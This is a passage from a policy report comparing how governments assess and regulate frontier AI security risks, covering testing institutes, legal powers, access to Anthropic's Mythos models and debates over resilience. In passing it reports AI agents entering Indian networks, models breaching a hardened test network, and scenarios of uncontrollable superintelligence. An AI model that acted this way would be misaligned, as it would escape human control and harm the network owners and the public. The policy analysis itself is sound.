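| China | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Drafting | Rivalry, dependence |
| United Arab Emirates | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No | Dependence |
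| European Union | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Misuse, loss of control |
| France | Yes | Yes | Yes | Through the EU | No | Misuse, dependence |
| Germany | Yes | Partly | Partly | Through the EU | No | Dependence |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Misuse, loss of control, dependence |
| Japan | Partly | Yes | Yes | Operators | Drafting | Misuse, dependence |
| South Korea | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Misuse, dependence |
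| Singapore | Partly | Yes | Partly | Operators | No | Misuse |
| Australia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Operators | No | Misuse, loss of control |
| India | Yes | Partly | Yes | Operators | No | Misuse, dependence |
| Russia | Partly | No | Partly | Unclear | No | Rivalry, dependence |
| Brazil | No | No | Partly | Bill pending | No | Dependence |
| Kenya | No | Partly | No | Bill pending | No | None clearly |
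| Nigeria | No | No | No | Bill pending | No | None clearly |

Most doubts about threat documents are about what kind of document counts. The Emirati warnings come from speeches by the head of cyber security, Singapore's from guidelines for companies, and Japan's from a plan that is mainly about adopting AI. South Korea's intelligence service has warned about a single Chinese app. The European Union has an action plan on cybersecurity and AI but no spy agency to assess threats. Russia complains about foreign restrictions on technology in its AI strategy, but that document is not a security strategy.

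China's regulator checks public chatbots before launch, but mainly for political content. Germany has cyber specialists but no public record of testing frontier models. India's cyber agency has used whatever models it could get to test systems, and Kenya has joined testing exercises led by other countries.

American funding is hard to identify because the June executive order mostly directs officials to look for existing grants. Germany has paid for research on using generative models in security work, which does little to make the models less dangerous. South Korea and Brazil have funded domestic models or computing, partly for economic growth. Singapore funded a research centre with a broader purpose than security, and Russia classifies its military spending.

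The American entry for legal power is the most debatable. Officials have no general authority over domestic developers, yet in June the Commerce Department used export law to make Anthropic cut off every foreign user of two models. The UAE steers G42 through the company's owners. In June 2026 it also created a Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data, which has enforcement powers according to Schwab and colleagues, but it is unclear how the authority would use them against a foreign developer. Russia can pressure its own companies without a specific statute. Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria have each used a privacy, competition or public safety power against a technology company while their AI bills are pending.

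The European Union requires signatories of its Code to report incidents quickly to the AI Office, but national authorities would lead most of the response. China is the hardest to classify in the last column because its guidance on loss of control is detailed but not binding.

The clearest similarity among the seventeen governments is that none has published a finished plan for a serious AI incident. Most noticed the danger of hacking first, and those without a frontier developer have generally spent more on securing their supply of AI than on examining it. They differ most in their legal powers. The European Union, China and South Korea can order a developer to fix a problem, while the United States and Britain, which have the best testers, mostly have to ask developers to do so.

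### Rules on models in twenty jurisdictions

An August 2026 study by Schwab and colleagues measures the legal part of the gap more exactly. It covers twenty AI middle powers. Fourteen of them are in the table, which otherwise lists only the United States, China and Russia. The other six are Chile, Israel, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland and Taiwan. The team chose the sample for regional spread and for the languages team members could read, so the study's percentages do not describe the world as a whole.

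The researchers read laws, guidance, strategies and bills published by July 30, 2026, and recorded each relevant provision separately. They found 382 provisions in 101 documents and sorted them into four areas, which follow a model from before its release to after something has gone wrong:

1. **Systemic risk assessment.** Somebody must look for dangers that could disrupt a whole sector or cause a serious incident. Fewer than a quarter of these provisions require the assessor to share the result with a named authority.
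2. **Evaluation and verification.** Somebody must test a model or check claims about it. Only 6 of 136 provisions are in binding law, and 90 let an organisation assess itself.
3. **Prohibitions and monitoring.** The state forbids a use, ability or outcome, or makes somebody watch for breaches. Of 127 prohibitions, one concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none concerns offensive cyber ability.
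4. **Serious incident reporting.** Somebody must notify an authority after serious harm. Only 3 of 27 provisions give both a deadline and a consequence for missing it.

The study also records where rules are missing, which most policy databases do not. A researcher could enter a "confirmed absence" only after searching the relevant ministries and regulators with a fixed set of terms and having an outside expert review the country report without finding another document. This distinguishes countries that have no rule from countries that nobody checked. The UAE, for example, has 32 provisions in the dataset but no duty to report a serious incident. A better search could still overturn a confirmed absence, particularly in the four languages the team read with machine translation.

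Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas. The paper's conclusion gives fifteen, but its results support either number, depending on whether EU law is counted for Germany. Both numbers are also on the high side because they include Chile, which has only a bill.

Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 per cent, are in binding law, and the European Union and Brazil account for more than half of those. Ten jurisdictions, including Japan, Kenya and Nigeria, have no binding provision of their own.

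Almost no jurisdiction outside the European Union legally requires developers to evaluate their models. The paper's abstract says that none does, but its detailed findings count Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act as a second such requirement. The two laws also use different criteria for which models are dangerous enough to regulate. A model trained with five times as many computing operations as the EU threshold would be classed as carrying systemic risk under EU law but fall outside the Korean category, which starts at ten times the EU threshold and adds two further conditions.

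These numbers count rules on models, so they are a poor measure of how seriously a government takes AI as a security matter. Schwab and colleagues left out defence and national security documents because many are secret, and they could not tell whether a document they failed to find was secret or did not exist. Brazil, for example, has the second-largest body of binding provisions, eighteen, but they come from criminal, judicial and electoral rules, and the country shows few signs of security concern. Britain has twelve, all in laws on online safety and on crime and policing. None of these provisions puts a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model, yet Britain has one of the world's most capable state laboratories for testing such models.

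Companies can also be under more pressure than the legal status of a rule suggests. A Japanese expert told the researchers that firms understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". In the UAE, a bank that ignored the central bank's AI guidance would risk its licence, although the guidance is not formally law. This pressure works on companies that already answer to a regulator, but it is unlikely to work on a developer in San Francisco that needs nothing from it.

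Most documents that call for a safety test do not name a benchmark or define what counts as failing. Only two provisions in the dataset call for "human uplift" testing, which measures how much a model adds to what a person could already do, for example in making a pathogen. Four call for tests of whether people can stop or override a system. A company could follow almost all of the published guidance without learning whether its model makes people more dangerous or whether people can control it.

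### Access to Mythos and later models

A government that is behind on testing needs access to the model as well as people who can test it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview mainly to American organisations, though heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* notes that the British institute was also allowed to test it. Other governments then had to negotiate for access. Officials have publicly confirmed that two of them, Japan and the European Union, have it, but others may have it without saying so.

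Japan came first. On June 2 Anthropic extended its programme for defenders to about 150 more organisations, after several weeks of work with its existing partners and the American government. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says each new member had to meet security requirements. Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026) reports that finance minister Satsuki Katayama confirmed the same day that the Japanese government and several financial institutions were among them. The digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, welcomed the wider access for "like-minded nations". Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026) says the government would not disclose whether any company outside finance was included, though Japan classes fifteen industries as critical infrastructure.

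Japan's AI Safety Institute had signed a memorandum with Anthropic seven months earlier. The institute's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。* (2025) describes an agreement to exchange information and good practice on evaluation methods, but does not mention access to unreleased models. The public promise of access to Mythos came through the finance ministers instead. Signing a memorandum with a developer may therefore not give a government access to the next restricted model.

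The June expansion reached organisations in more than fifteen countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* relays a Financial Times list that includes Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India and South Korea. The recipients were not necessarily governments. India's IT ministry was still asking for the model in July, even though an Indian organisation had apparently had it for a month. A company with access can repair its own software and may not tell officials what it found.

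Even this access was insecure. On June 12 the United States issued the export order that led Anthropic to switch off the newer Mythos 5 and Fable 5 worldwide. Two weeks later the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 institutions, all of them American (Albergotti and Smith (2026), in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). The order did not name the earlier Mythos Preview, so Japan may have kept its access to that model. America's allies nonetheless learned that Washington could cut them off from a new model overnight and restore access to American companies first.

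The European Union waited longest. Anthropic offered ENISA, the Union's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos after a meeting with the European Commission in San Francisco on May 29. The Union first had to set up a secure way to use the model (Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*). According to heise online, the two sides also had to agree on how much access Anthropic could have to EU systems while European bodies used the model. Both had reason to be concerned, since Anthropic had to protect the model from theft and the agency had to protect its findings.

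Thirty members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission in May asking for access, and Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing because of short notice. The Commission's spokesman said that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access if needed (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). On September 10 the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5, but it has not said whether the politicians' pressure made a difference.

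OpenAI gave ENISA access much faster. The agency had GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on September 3, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, and had earlier received GPT-5.6-Cyber, as Newman (2026) reports in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*. The contrast suggests that a developer's willingness matters at least as much as European law. Few details of the access terms are public. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that the agency did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, and The Next Web found that neither side would say which configuration ENISA was testing. If the safeguards were on, ENISA would learn much less about what an attacker could do with a stolen copy.

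ENISA got a Mythos model five months after Anthropic announced the first one. Open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber ability by about the same amount of time, so a defender who waits that long may receive a restricted model at about the time criminals can download something nearly as good. Early access is valuable mostly because it gives a bank or power company months before then to repair flaws that few attackers can yet find.

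### What international bodies can supply

A government that can neither test models nor obtain them can still learn from governments that test them. Those governments communicate mainly through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

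Members have run the same tests on the same models in several languages and compared their results, and in 2025 they did this with AI agents. The exercise was mainly about testing methods. Two laboratories can get different scores from one model because they give it different tools or a different number of attempts, and a small institute can learn this from a larger one rather than from its own mistakes. But the network has no restricted models to share and no authority over developers. It also offers limited help to a country like Nigeria, which was not a founding member and has no testing institute that could take part.

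The International AI Safety Report is easier to use. Governments commissioned it after the Bletchley summit, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the large group of experts who write it. They review the published evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how well safeguards work, but they do not recommend policies. Officials in any country can read it for free, and it gives them shared definitions. Schwab and colleagues, for instance, drew on it to define loss of control. However, the second edition came out in February 2026, two months before Mythos, so a ministry that relied on it alone would have been badly out of date by the summer.

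The United Nations has set up two bodies with a wider membership. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts from around the world, who are to summarise the evidence each year without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance lets every member state discuss that evidence, including those not invited to smaller meetings. The General Assembly limited both to non-military AI and scheduled the first two dialogues for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

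A scientific panel can tell a health ministry in a poor country that AI agents have entered real networks and why this matters, but not whether the model used in the ministry's hospitals would do the same in their systems. Chatham House also doubts that the United Nations has the speed or technical capacity to keep up with AI, particularly after spending cuts, and warns that consensus decisions tend to be limited to what the least willing state will accept.

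All three sources pass on what others have already found. None collects confidential incident reports from every developer and looks for patterns, and Schwab and colleagues found no body in their sample with that job either. If one model caused similar small failures in hospitals in Kenya, Brazil and India, each government might see an isolated fault, and only the developer could connect them.

### Whether coordination has to wait for a crisis

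Chatham House thinks serious international coordination on AI may come only after something has gone badly wrong. Its argument starts with the United States and China, the two governments that matter most. The United States can regulate its companies at home whenever it wants, so it gains little from a treaty that limits them. China cannot accept inspectors, who would need to see confidential model weights and training methods. No international institution can overrule either government.

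The companies hold the information that regulators need and have far more money. Britain initially gave its institute £100 million over two years, which Chatham House calculates is less than the major private laboratories spend in a week. Governments also find it harder than before to agree on what counts as credible evidence. On this account, a durable system will appear only when doing nothing becomes politically worse for governments than coordinating. Schwab and colleagues, summarising the argument, add that governments would also need existing institutions to build on.

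Much of what happened in 2026 supports this. Washington and Beijing opened a dialogue but did not agree on any binding limits for developers. Neither signed the declaration at a February summit on the responsible use of military AI, which only 35 of 85 states signed (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Policies for Defense and Security*). The summer's testing incidents drew far more attention from leaders but did not lead to a treaty, which is what Chatham House would expect from incidents that did little lasting damage.

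The hope that a crisis would bring governments together is the weaker part of the argument. In June, alarm over powerful models led the United States to cut off its allies along with its rivals. A larger scare could easily have the same effect, with each government seizing whatever models and chips it controls.

Others expect coordination to grow out of routine work. Schwab and colleagues cite Hodes (2026), who accepts that the obstacles are structural but predicts "convergence through practice". Voluntary commitments would gradually become shared ways of assessing models, then common standards, and then market expectations that companies treat much like regulation. This does not require a treaty, because if several large economies refuse to buy a model without the same test results, its developer will produce them, wherever it is based.

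There is some evidence that governments can change what companies do through ordinary bureaucratic relationships, without waiting for a disaster. Japan's 2026 procurement guideline requires suppliers of generative AI to show that their systems have passed checks, and to repeat the checks after a major update. Financial supervisors have gone further than most AI ministries, because banks already report to them and expect questions about any guidance they ignore.

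But practice can also entrench differences between countries. Governments that ask for tests without defining a pass have no common standard to converge on. Christoph, in a 2026 paper that Schwab and colleagues discuss, warns that companies fill such gaps with their own interpretations for each country, which become expensive to unify later. Convergence through practice is most plausible for documents, tests and incident reports. Purchasing rules seem much less likely to persuade the US or Chinese government to stop a dangerous project that it considered vital to its security.

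The two views are therefore more compatible than they first appear. Shared practice could give smaller states better information within a few years, while binding limits on frontier development may well require a crisis. Preparing for shared practice would also help with binding limits, since coordination after a crisis needs institutions to build on.

Almost any government that is behind can take one inexpensive step. Schwab and colleagues relay a proposal by Iradukunda for countries to keep a database of serious AI incidents, use the same categories of harm as the European Code of Practice, and share the records with the EU AI Office. Kenya, which has promised a reporting channel but not yet built one, could design it this way from the start. Unlike Kenya, the AI Office can demand documents from a developer or restrict its model in Europe. Kenya would lose some independence, because the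 better-resourced partner usually chooses the methods and priorities. The office would also have no duty to act on a failure that affected only Kenyans.

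## Why many governments have not followed

Few governments have built a laboratory that can test frontier models, and fewer can order a developer to fix a model, although much of the evidence from 2026 was public. There are six common explanations, and the remedy depends on which is right. A government that lacks specialists can train or borrow them, but training will not persuade a government that has considered the danger and decided it is small.

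### No frontier developer at home

A government often learns about a dangerous model from the company that built it. Anthropic discussed Mythos with American officials, while Japan's finance minister was still waiting for access weeks after the announcement. India's cyber agency found out that AI agents had entered Indian networks only because the agents' developers told it. Officials in a country without a frontier developer tend to hear about such models and incidents late, and they are less likely to have a former colleague at the company they can call.

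Britain counts against this explanation. Nearly all the developers it deals with are foreign, yet its institute tests many of their models before release. The institute gained this access by hiring people the developers found useful, and it started in 2023, long before Mythos. However, Google DeepMind's London headquarters gives Britain a supply of researchers that most countries lack, so it is an imperfect counterexample.

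Officials with an AI developer in their country have a chance to learn about the danger, but they may not take it. The United Arab Emirates has no public testing body, although few states outside the United States and China have closer contact with developers. Abu Dhabi's funds own shares in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, a state institute builds the Falcon models, and the national security adviser controls G42. Shareholders presumably hear more about revenue than about models' hacking abilities, though a large one could ask. In the United States, where most frontier developers were already based, the administration was promising in 2025 to free them from constraints.

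### Too few people who can examine a model

A ministry without specialists cannot judge a developer's claims, and developers have little reason to share an unreleased model with people who cannot examine it properly. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of 72 works on AI sovereignty and related subjects, observes that regulators may have strong legal powers but too few qualified staff to use them. The European AI Office's safety team, for example, is much smaller than outside experts recommended. Most governments have also given the work to offices that already had another job. Schwab and colleagues identified 144 public bodies with a role in governing general-purpose AI, and nearly four in five existed before they took on that role.

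A shortage of specialists has not kept Kenya and Nigeria from drafting demanding duties for AI providers. A legislature can require risk assessments without employing anyone who could carry them out. But both countries' rules are still bills, and the commissioner who would enforce Kenya's rules does not yet exist. The shortage helps explain why neither country tests models on its own, and it may later weaken enforcement.

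Germany does not fit the explanation either. It is rich, and its federal cyber agency has published technical studies of AI threats for years, but at the start of 2026 the country had no institute devoted to testing frontier models. The government had specialists who could have staffed one, but it used them for other work.

### Economic hopes and sovereign AI

Many governments see AI mainly as an economic opportunity they might miss. Schwab and colleagues note that much domestic AI policy aims to secure a fair share of the benefits, through computing power, skills and models in local languages, and that many governments find this more pressing than the risks. Tran adds that a national strategy makes some risks more visible than others. An industry ministry writing the strategy can most easily see the risk of falling behind.

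Governments can spend almost unlimited money pursuing sovereign AI. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) suggests that states want it for economic gain, competitive advantage and national power. The paper compares it to air power, since a country that buys fighter aircraft but cannot build them always depends on the seller. In the paper's model, growth in one resource exposes a shortage of another, so a government that obtains enough chips next has to fund electricity, then cooling water or skilled workers. If leaders also measure themselves against a rival, an arms race may follow. The model is a diagram of supposed causes and does not measure their effects, but it fits the steady growth of national plans.

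Budgets provide the best evidence of governments' priorities. Canada, India and the United Arab Emirates have all spent far more on computing and domestic models than on testing. Expert advice often encourages this priority. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for sovereign AI strategies as a response to the United States and China.

However, heavy spending on sovereign AI does not prove that it crowded out work on security. Canada set up its safety institute before it bought a stake in the developer Cohere, and its ministers spent the autumn of 2026 campaigning for international controls. Sovereign AI is also a response to one security risk, dependence on foreign suppliers. These governments have given that risk priority, and addressing it also creates jobs. Tran's review suggests that they need testers even for this purpose, because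 a model hosted at home may still rely on foreign chips and updates, and a ministry that cannot evaluate the model has to trust the supplier's claims about it.

### Leaving the risk to Washington

An American ally might reasonably expect the United States to monitor its own AI companies. Chatham House describes a strategy in which a state commits fully to one superpower's technology in return for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. The UAE has come close to doing this. Such a state could decide that its own testing laboratory would only duplicate American work.

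Switzerland is the clearest documented case of a government leaving AI regulation to others. It has only one relevant instrument in the study by Schwab and colleagues, and an expert who reviewed the findings attributed this to reliance on the EU AI Act, which gives the Swiss some protection because it binds any developer that sells in the EU. No government has said as openly that it relies on the United States to address the danger of frontier models. The American procedure would offer it little protection, since developers take part voluntarily and officials designate models only for their cyber abilities.

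Britain again counts against the explanation, because it is a very close American ally but does its own testing. Events in 2026 also made reliance on the United States less attractive. In May, Anton Leicht predicted in *Threading the Needle*, an AI policy newsletter, that access to frontier AI would soon be "scarce and selective". A month later, the American export order led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. India responded by planning infrastructure under its own control, and Japan put "AI Sovereignty" into its national plan. Both governments were worried about losing access to models, which suggests that they had relied on the United States more for the models than for protection from them.

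### War, debt and other nearer threats

Ministers and security staff have limited time, and many must deal with disasters that have already begun before they can consider a possible AI catastrophe. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht calls the governments of middle powers "strategically and fiscally overextended", with nothing to spare for global missions. After the Iranian strikes, Emirati officials reportedly had to rethink how to protect their data centres. Kenya's president withdrew a tax bill in June 2024 after deadly protests, and a government in that position would struggle to justify paying AI testers enough to compete with Californian salaries.

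A military threat does not always keep a government from acting on AI. South Korea borders a nuclear-armed enemy and has one of the few binding laws on advanced models. War can also draw attention to AI, as it has in Ukraine, where officials have had to analyse malware that gets its instructions from a language model. Lack of money does not explain every gap either. A laboratory is expensive, but naming AI in a threat assessment or agreeing whom to call at a developer costs almost nothing, and most governments have not made any such agreement with a developer public.

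### A judgement that the danger is overstated

Some governments may have considered the danger and decided it did not justify special measures. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a well-known argument for calm in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They reject treating AI as a separate species that might become superintelligent and act on its own. A response, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Governments also have reason to want it to be true, since judging the danger to be small saves them money and trouble.

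India provides the best official evidence of such a judgement. Its November 2025 guidelines named loss of control as a risk but concluded that the country did not need a separate AI law. Eleven months later, India's IT minister said the risks now justified one. The government had evidently considered the question and revised its answer in response to new evidence.

The explanation fits Kenya and Nigeria less well. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, so they had already officially accepted that misuse and loss of control were serious. Signing required little of them, but a government that thought the danger imaginary had no obvious reason to sign. The two governments may have believed that the danger was real but that only the United States and China could do anything about it.

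### Leicht's case for governing deployment

Leicht turns that belief into advice. A fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, he takes advanced AI seriously but thinks middle powers waste their effort when they try to change how American and Chinese companies develop it. His argument runs as follows:

1. Efforts to influence development from outside, through market rules, lobbying and treaties, have achieved little. Countries that supply the chip industry do have real leverage, but using it would ruin their own economies.
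2. Setting conditions on access to a market worked for European privacy law partly because mid-level officials negotiated it before presidents and voters took much interest. AI now has everyone's attention.
3. If a European rule becomes truly burdensome, the developer can ask the American government for help, and Europe fears retaliation.
4. The attempt has a cost even when it fails. It uses up a country's bargaining power for the benefit of the whole world, and American opponents of regulation can dismiss safety rules as a foreign import.
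5. The same effort would achieve more at home, in defences against misuse and in help for workers and industries that AI disrupts.

The last step depends on Leicht's prediction that criminals will target middle powers early, because their people are rich and their governments less prepared. He also sees an advantage in weakness, because a government that cannot regulate the models has to pay for defences, whereas a worried American government may try to regulate them.

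The rules governments have enacted partly support Leicht's argument. Outside the EU, most duties already fall on the organisations that deploy, buy or host AI, and some of these work without a new statute. For example, financial supervisors in Britain, Israel, South Korea and the UAE have issued guidance that banks have good reason to follow. According to a Chilean expert cited by Schwab and colleagues, companies at first resisted a recommendation from the country's consumer agency, but chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI.

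But rules on deployment cannot fix what a developer has built into the model. For example, whether a model can generate sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety tuning, and a hospital or bank using the model controls neither. Schwab and colleagues found that rules for particular sectors rarely apply to the model itself, and that the few that do are not enforceable. Prohibitions also target what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what a system can do, so officials usually have to wait for harm before they can act.

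In the Indian incidents, the agents came from developers' own research and testing, so India had no deployment to regulate. But the victims could have kept the agents out by protecting their passwords, the kind of domestic defence that Leicht recommends.

Leicht's claim about European weakness has not yet been fully tested. He wrote before the Commission could enforce its rules on frontier models, and the Commission has since demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. If it orders an expensive change and then retreats under American pressure, he will have been right. The study of enacted rules cannot show whether he is right, because it records what the rules require and not how developers respond.

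Other writers share Leicht's preference for deployment. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. WiredGov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026), a commentary aimed at Britain and Canada, adds that models close to the frontier are good enough for most uses.

In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, an interview from June 2026, Leicht nonetheless urged these countries to band together and build their own frontier models. According to Reed, who conducted the interview, Leicht thinks this probably won't happen. His fallback is for each country to work out what will stay scarce if intelligence becomes abundant, and to secure a position in supplying it.

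### Preparing for the hardest scenarios

The report that Cass-Beggs and da Mota wrote after the 2025 workshop with Canadian security officials asks much more of such governments. Its scenarios for 2030 vary how capable AI becomes, whether people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier:

| Scenario | State of AI in 2030 | Main danger | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | About today's level, easier to control | Misuse | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
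| Precarious Precipice | Advanced, but short of human level across the board | People gradually lose their role in decisions | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more superintelligences that people can control | Very fast, AI-driven war | Cooperate to reduce the risk of conflict |
| Hyperpower | One superintelligence that people can control | Global tyranny | Cooperate so that it serves humanity |
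| Rogue ASI | At least one superintelligence that nobody can control | Human extinction | Cooperate to prevent anyone from building it |

Leicht could accept the first row and much of the second. In the other three rows, stronger hospital networks or retrained workers would offer little protection, which is why Cass-Beggs and da Mota emphasize international agreement so strongly. If the leading powers refuse, the two want other governments to prepare agreements that those powers could join later. Leicht rejects a similar argument, made for a United Nations call for "red lines" on AI, because he cannot see any American government, even a Democratic one, letting foreigners dictate its AI policy.

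The disagreement is mainly about whether American politics could change quickly, which nobody can know. Workshop participants considered what would happen if each scenario came true but did not estimate how likely it was, so the report cannot show that preparing for the worst scenarios deserves a large budget. It does make a good case for cheap preparation. A government can hold an exercise, review its emergency powers and decide who would speak to the developers without first settling whether superintelligence is two or fifty years away.

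### Which explanations fit the record

Japan is the most useful case because its government rewrote its national plan within months of Mythos, while little else there changed. Between December 2025 and July 2026 Japan gained no frontier developer, its institute stayed small, and it remained an American ally with heavy public debt. India reconsidered its position on an AI law after a summer of incidents. Some governments, then, had held back largely because the danger seemed remote. A demonstration changed their approach, but mostly to hacking, the danger they had seen.

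Economic priorities best explain where governments spent their money. The shortage of specialists explains why many governments do not test models, but not why their laws differ so much. The lack of a domestic AI developer explains less. It can delay when a government learns of new developments, but Britain overcame that disadvantage, and the United Arab Emirates has not used its advantages. The evidence that more immediate threats explain inaction is weaker still, since it consists mostly of the plausible observation that governments are occupied with other problems.

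Many smaller states may have held back because they lack staff, rely on the United States, or believe the problem is beyond their control. Nobody can yet tell which, because any of these reasons would produce a government that signs declarations but has no laboratory and no binding rules. Cabinet papers or rejected budget requests might reveal the reason. If a partner lent Kenya trained evaluators and the Kenyan government still did nothing with their findings, that would also show that a lack of staff had not been the main obstacle there.

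### Security language and the race

Governments that have held back may be right. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, argues that the language of national security has made AI policy more dangerous. Abiri accepts that AI threatens security but criticizes what he calls the Regulation Sacrifice, the belief that a country should put off safety rules until it has won the race. He rejects the three assumptions this belief depends on: that a lead lasts, that rules cause serious delay, and that arriving first makes a country safer overall.

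On the first, he points out that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one in a popular chatbot ranking fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. The ranking reflects which answers users prefer, so it is a weak measure of military value. The British institute's comparison of cyber abilities is more relevant, and it also showed a lag of only months. But a few months can be valuable if defenders use them to fix software, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos.

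The second assumption is harder to judge. Abiri relies heavily on evidence from other industries, especially research on environmental rules that encouraged companies to innovate. AI developers have delayed or withheld some releases in Europe, so rules probably have some downsides.

Abiri challenges the third assumption by arguing that weak rules create different dangers over time. In the near term, they leave countries open to cyberattacks and AI-generated disinformation. Later they let the ability to make biological weapons spread, and in the long term they encourage states to deploy systems that nobody can control. Abiri also rejects the reply that democracies must build the most powerful AI first so that it reflects their values. He argues that a country that races without safeguards will soon lose its model to theft or copying, and that an authoritarian rival need only acquire it.

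China has made a similar trade-off on a smaller scale. Its 2023 rules on generative AI dropped a proposal for blanket pre-launch licensing but kept registration, security assessments and political controls on content. American officials have presented their preference for voluntary checks as a way to stay ahead, much as Abiri would expect. But the export order of June 2026 fits his account less well, because it restricted a developer more severely than any American safety rule has. Security arguments can therefore lead to severe restrictions as well as deregulation, though in this case officials aimed the restrictions at foreigners.

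### National security and international security

A related objection is that a policy can make one country safer while making the world more dangerous. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that export controls might leave only the United States and its allies with the most advanced models, at least for a time, and that they might be able to make this lead last. That prospect may reassure American officials, but it would give Chinese officials a reason to hurry, steal the technology or prepare for conflict. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which each side's attempt to protect itself makes the other feel less safe.

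The military advantage from AI may also be smaller than it looks. The United States had far better technology than the Taliban and still left Afghanistan in 2021, because most wars depend on how much a country is willing to spend and endure. If better technology often fails to decide wars, it is a weaker reason to accept the risks of an AI race.

Some critics who make this objection would still involve security agencies, but want them to define the threat more precisely. Officials could treat the open release of a model with dangerous hacking skills, or the use of AI in nuclear command, as a security problem without treating every advance in a rival's laboratory as one. This distinction matters for the governments that have not followed, because most of them are not racing anyone. A Kenyan team that tested models for biological risk would not alarm the American or Chinese government. The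 objection is strongest against policies based on rivalry risk, and much weaker against work on misuse or loss of control.

### What security agencies can add

Defenders of the security approach can point to practical advantages. The NSA can check what a model can do against classified knowledge of real attacks. Canada and Britain can exchange sensitive findings through Five Eyes channels that an industry ministry would not normally have. Security officials can also act quickly. The White House had an order on dangerous models less than two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, while India's consultation paper on an AI law was still overdue in December.

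Speed and secrecy have drawbacks. Nobody outside the American government can check the NSA's threshold for a dangerous model, and the June export order cut off allies overnight. If a state went further and took control of frontier development, fewer projects could be careless or fall into criminal hands, but a few officials would gain enormous power and foreign rivals might become more hostile.

A government can test AI without handing the work entirely to either a spy agency or a consumer regulator. The British institute sits in a civilian department, publishes many of its findings and works with the intelligence services when it needs to. France has divided control of its institute between security and economic officials. Both arrangements give testers some access to secret information without leaving the whole subject to security officials.

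### The case for resilience

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan warn against "extraordinary" measures. They consider a measure more extraordinary the more it restricts people before there is evidence of harm, burdens companies for what criminals might do with their products, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. Voluntary testing before release ranks low on this scale, and requiring a licence for every new model would rank high.

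Many governments object mainly that controls on dangerous AI abilities depend on a single barrier. Nuclear inspectors can watch for enriched uranium, but AI has no equivalent material, and open models follow closed ones within months. To keep dangerous abilities scarce, governments would have to restrict open models, then online access, and perhaps the movement of researchers. Even then, a cheaper way to train models could make the controls ineffective.

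They prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from attacks from any source. For computer networks, this involves rewarding people who report flaws, patching faster, and using AI to help test systems at schools, hospitals and power grids. For biology, it involves screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, since an attacker would need more than a model's instructions. They point out that automated tools have been better than people at finding some software flaws for years. Anyone could download those tools, but defenders gained from them because they knew their own systems better than attackers did.

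In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence and say it must become central. They also believe that AI will transform society and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, so a government can favour resilience without thinking AI is weak. Writers with other starting points agree on much of this. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner notes that a task which once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good laptop a couple of years later. She calls this interval an adaptation buffer and wants governments to use it to build defences. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper (Jackson, 2026), treats resilience as part of how a country competes in AI.

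Resilience is especially attractive to a government with no power over AI developers, because it can start work at home without US permission. It also helps against several risks at once. A hospital with good backups, for example, can recover from damage caused by a criminal, a foreign state or a runaway AI agent.

Resilience has limits, however. The Astra models succeeded against a hardened network. Although that network had no human defenders, their success suggests that ordinary good practice may not be enough for long. Resilience would also do little against a superintelligence that nobody controls.

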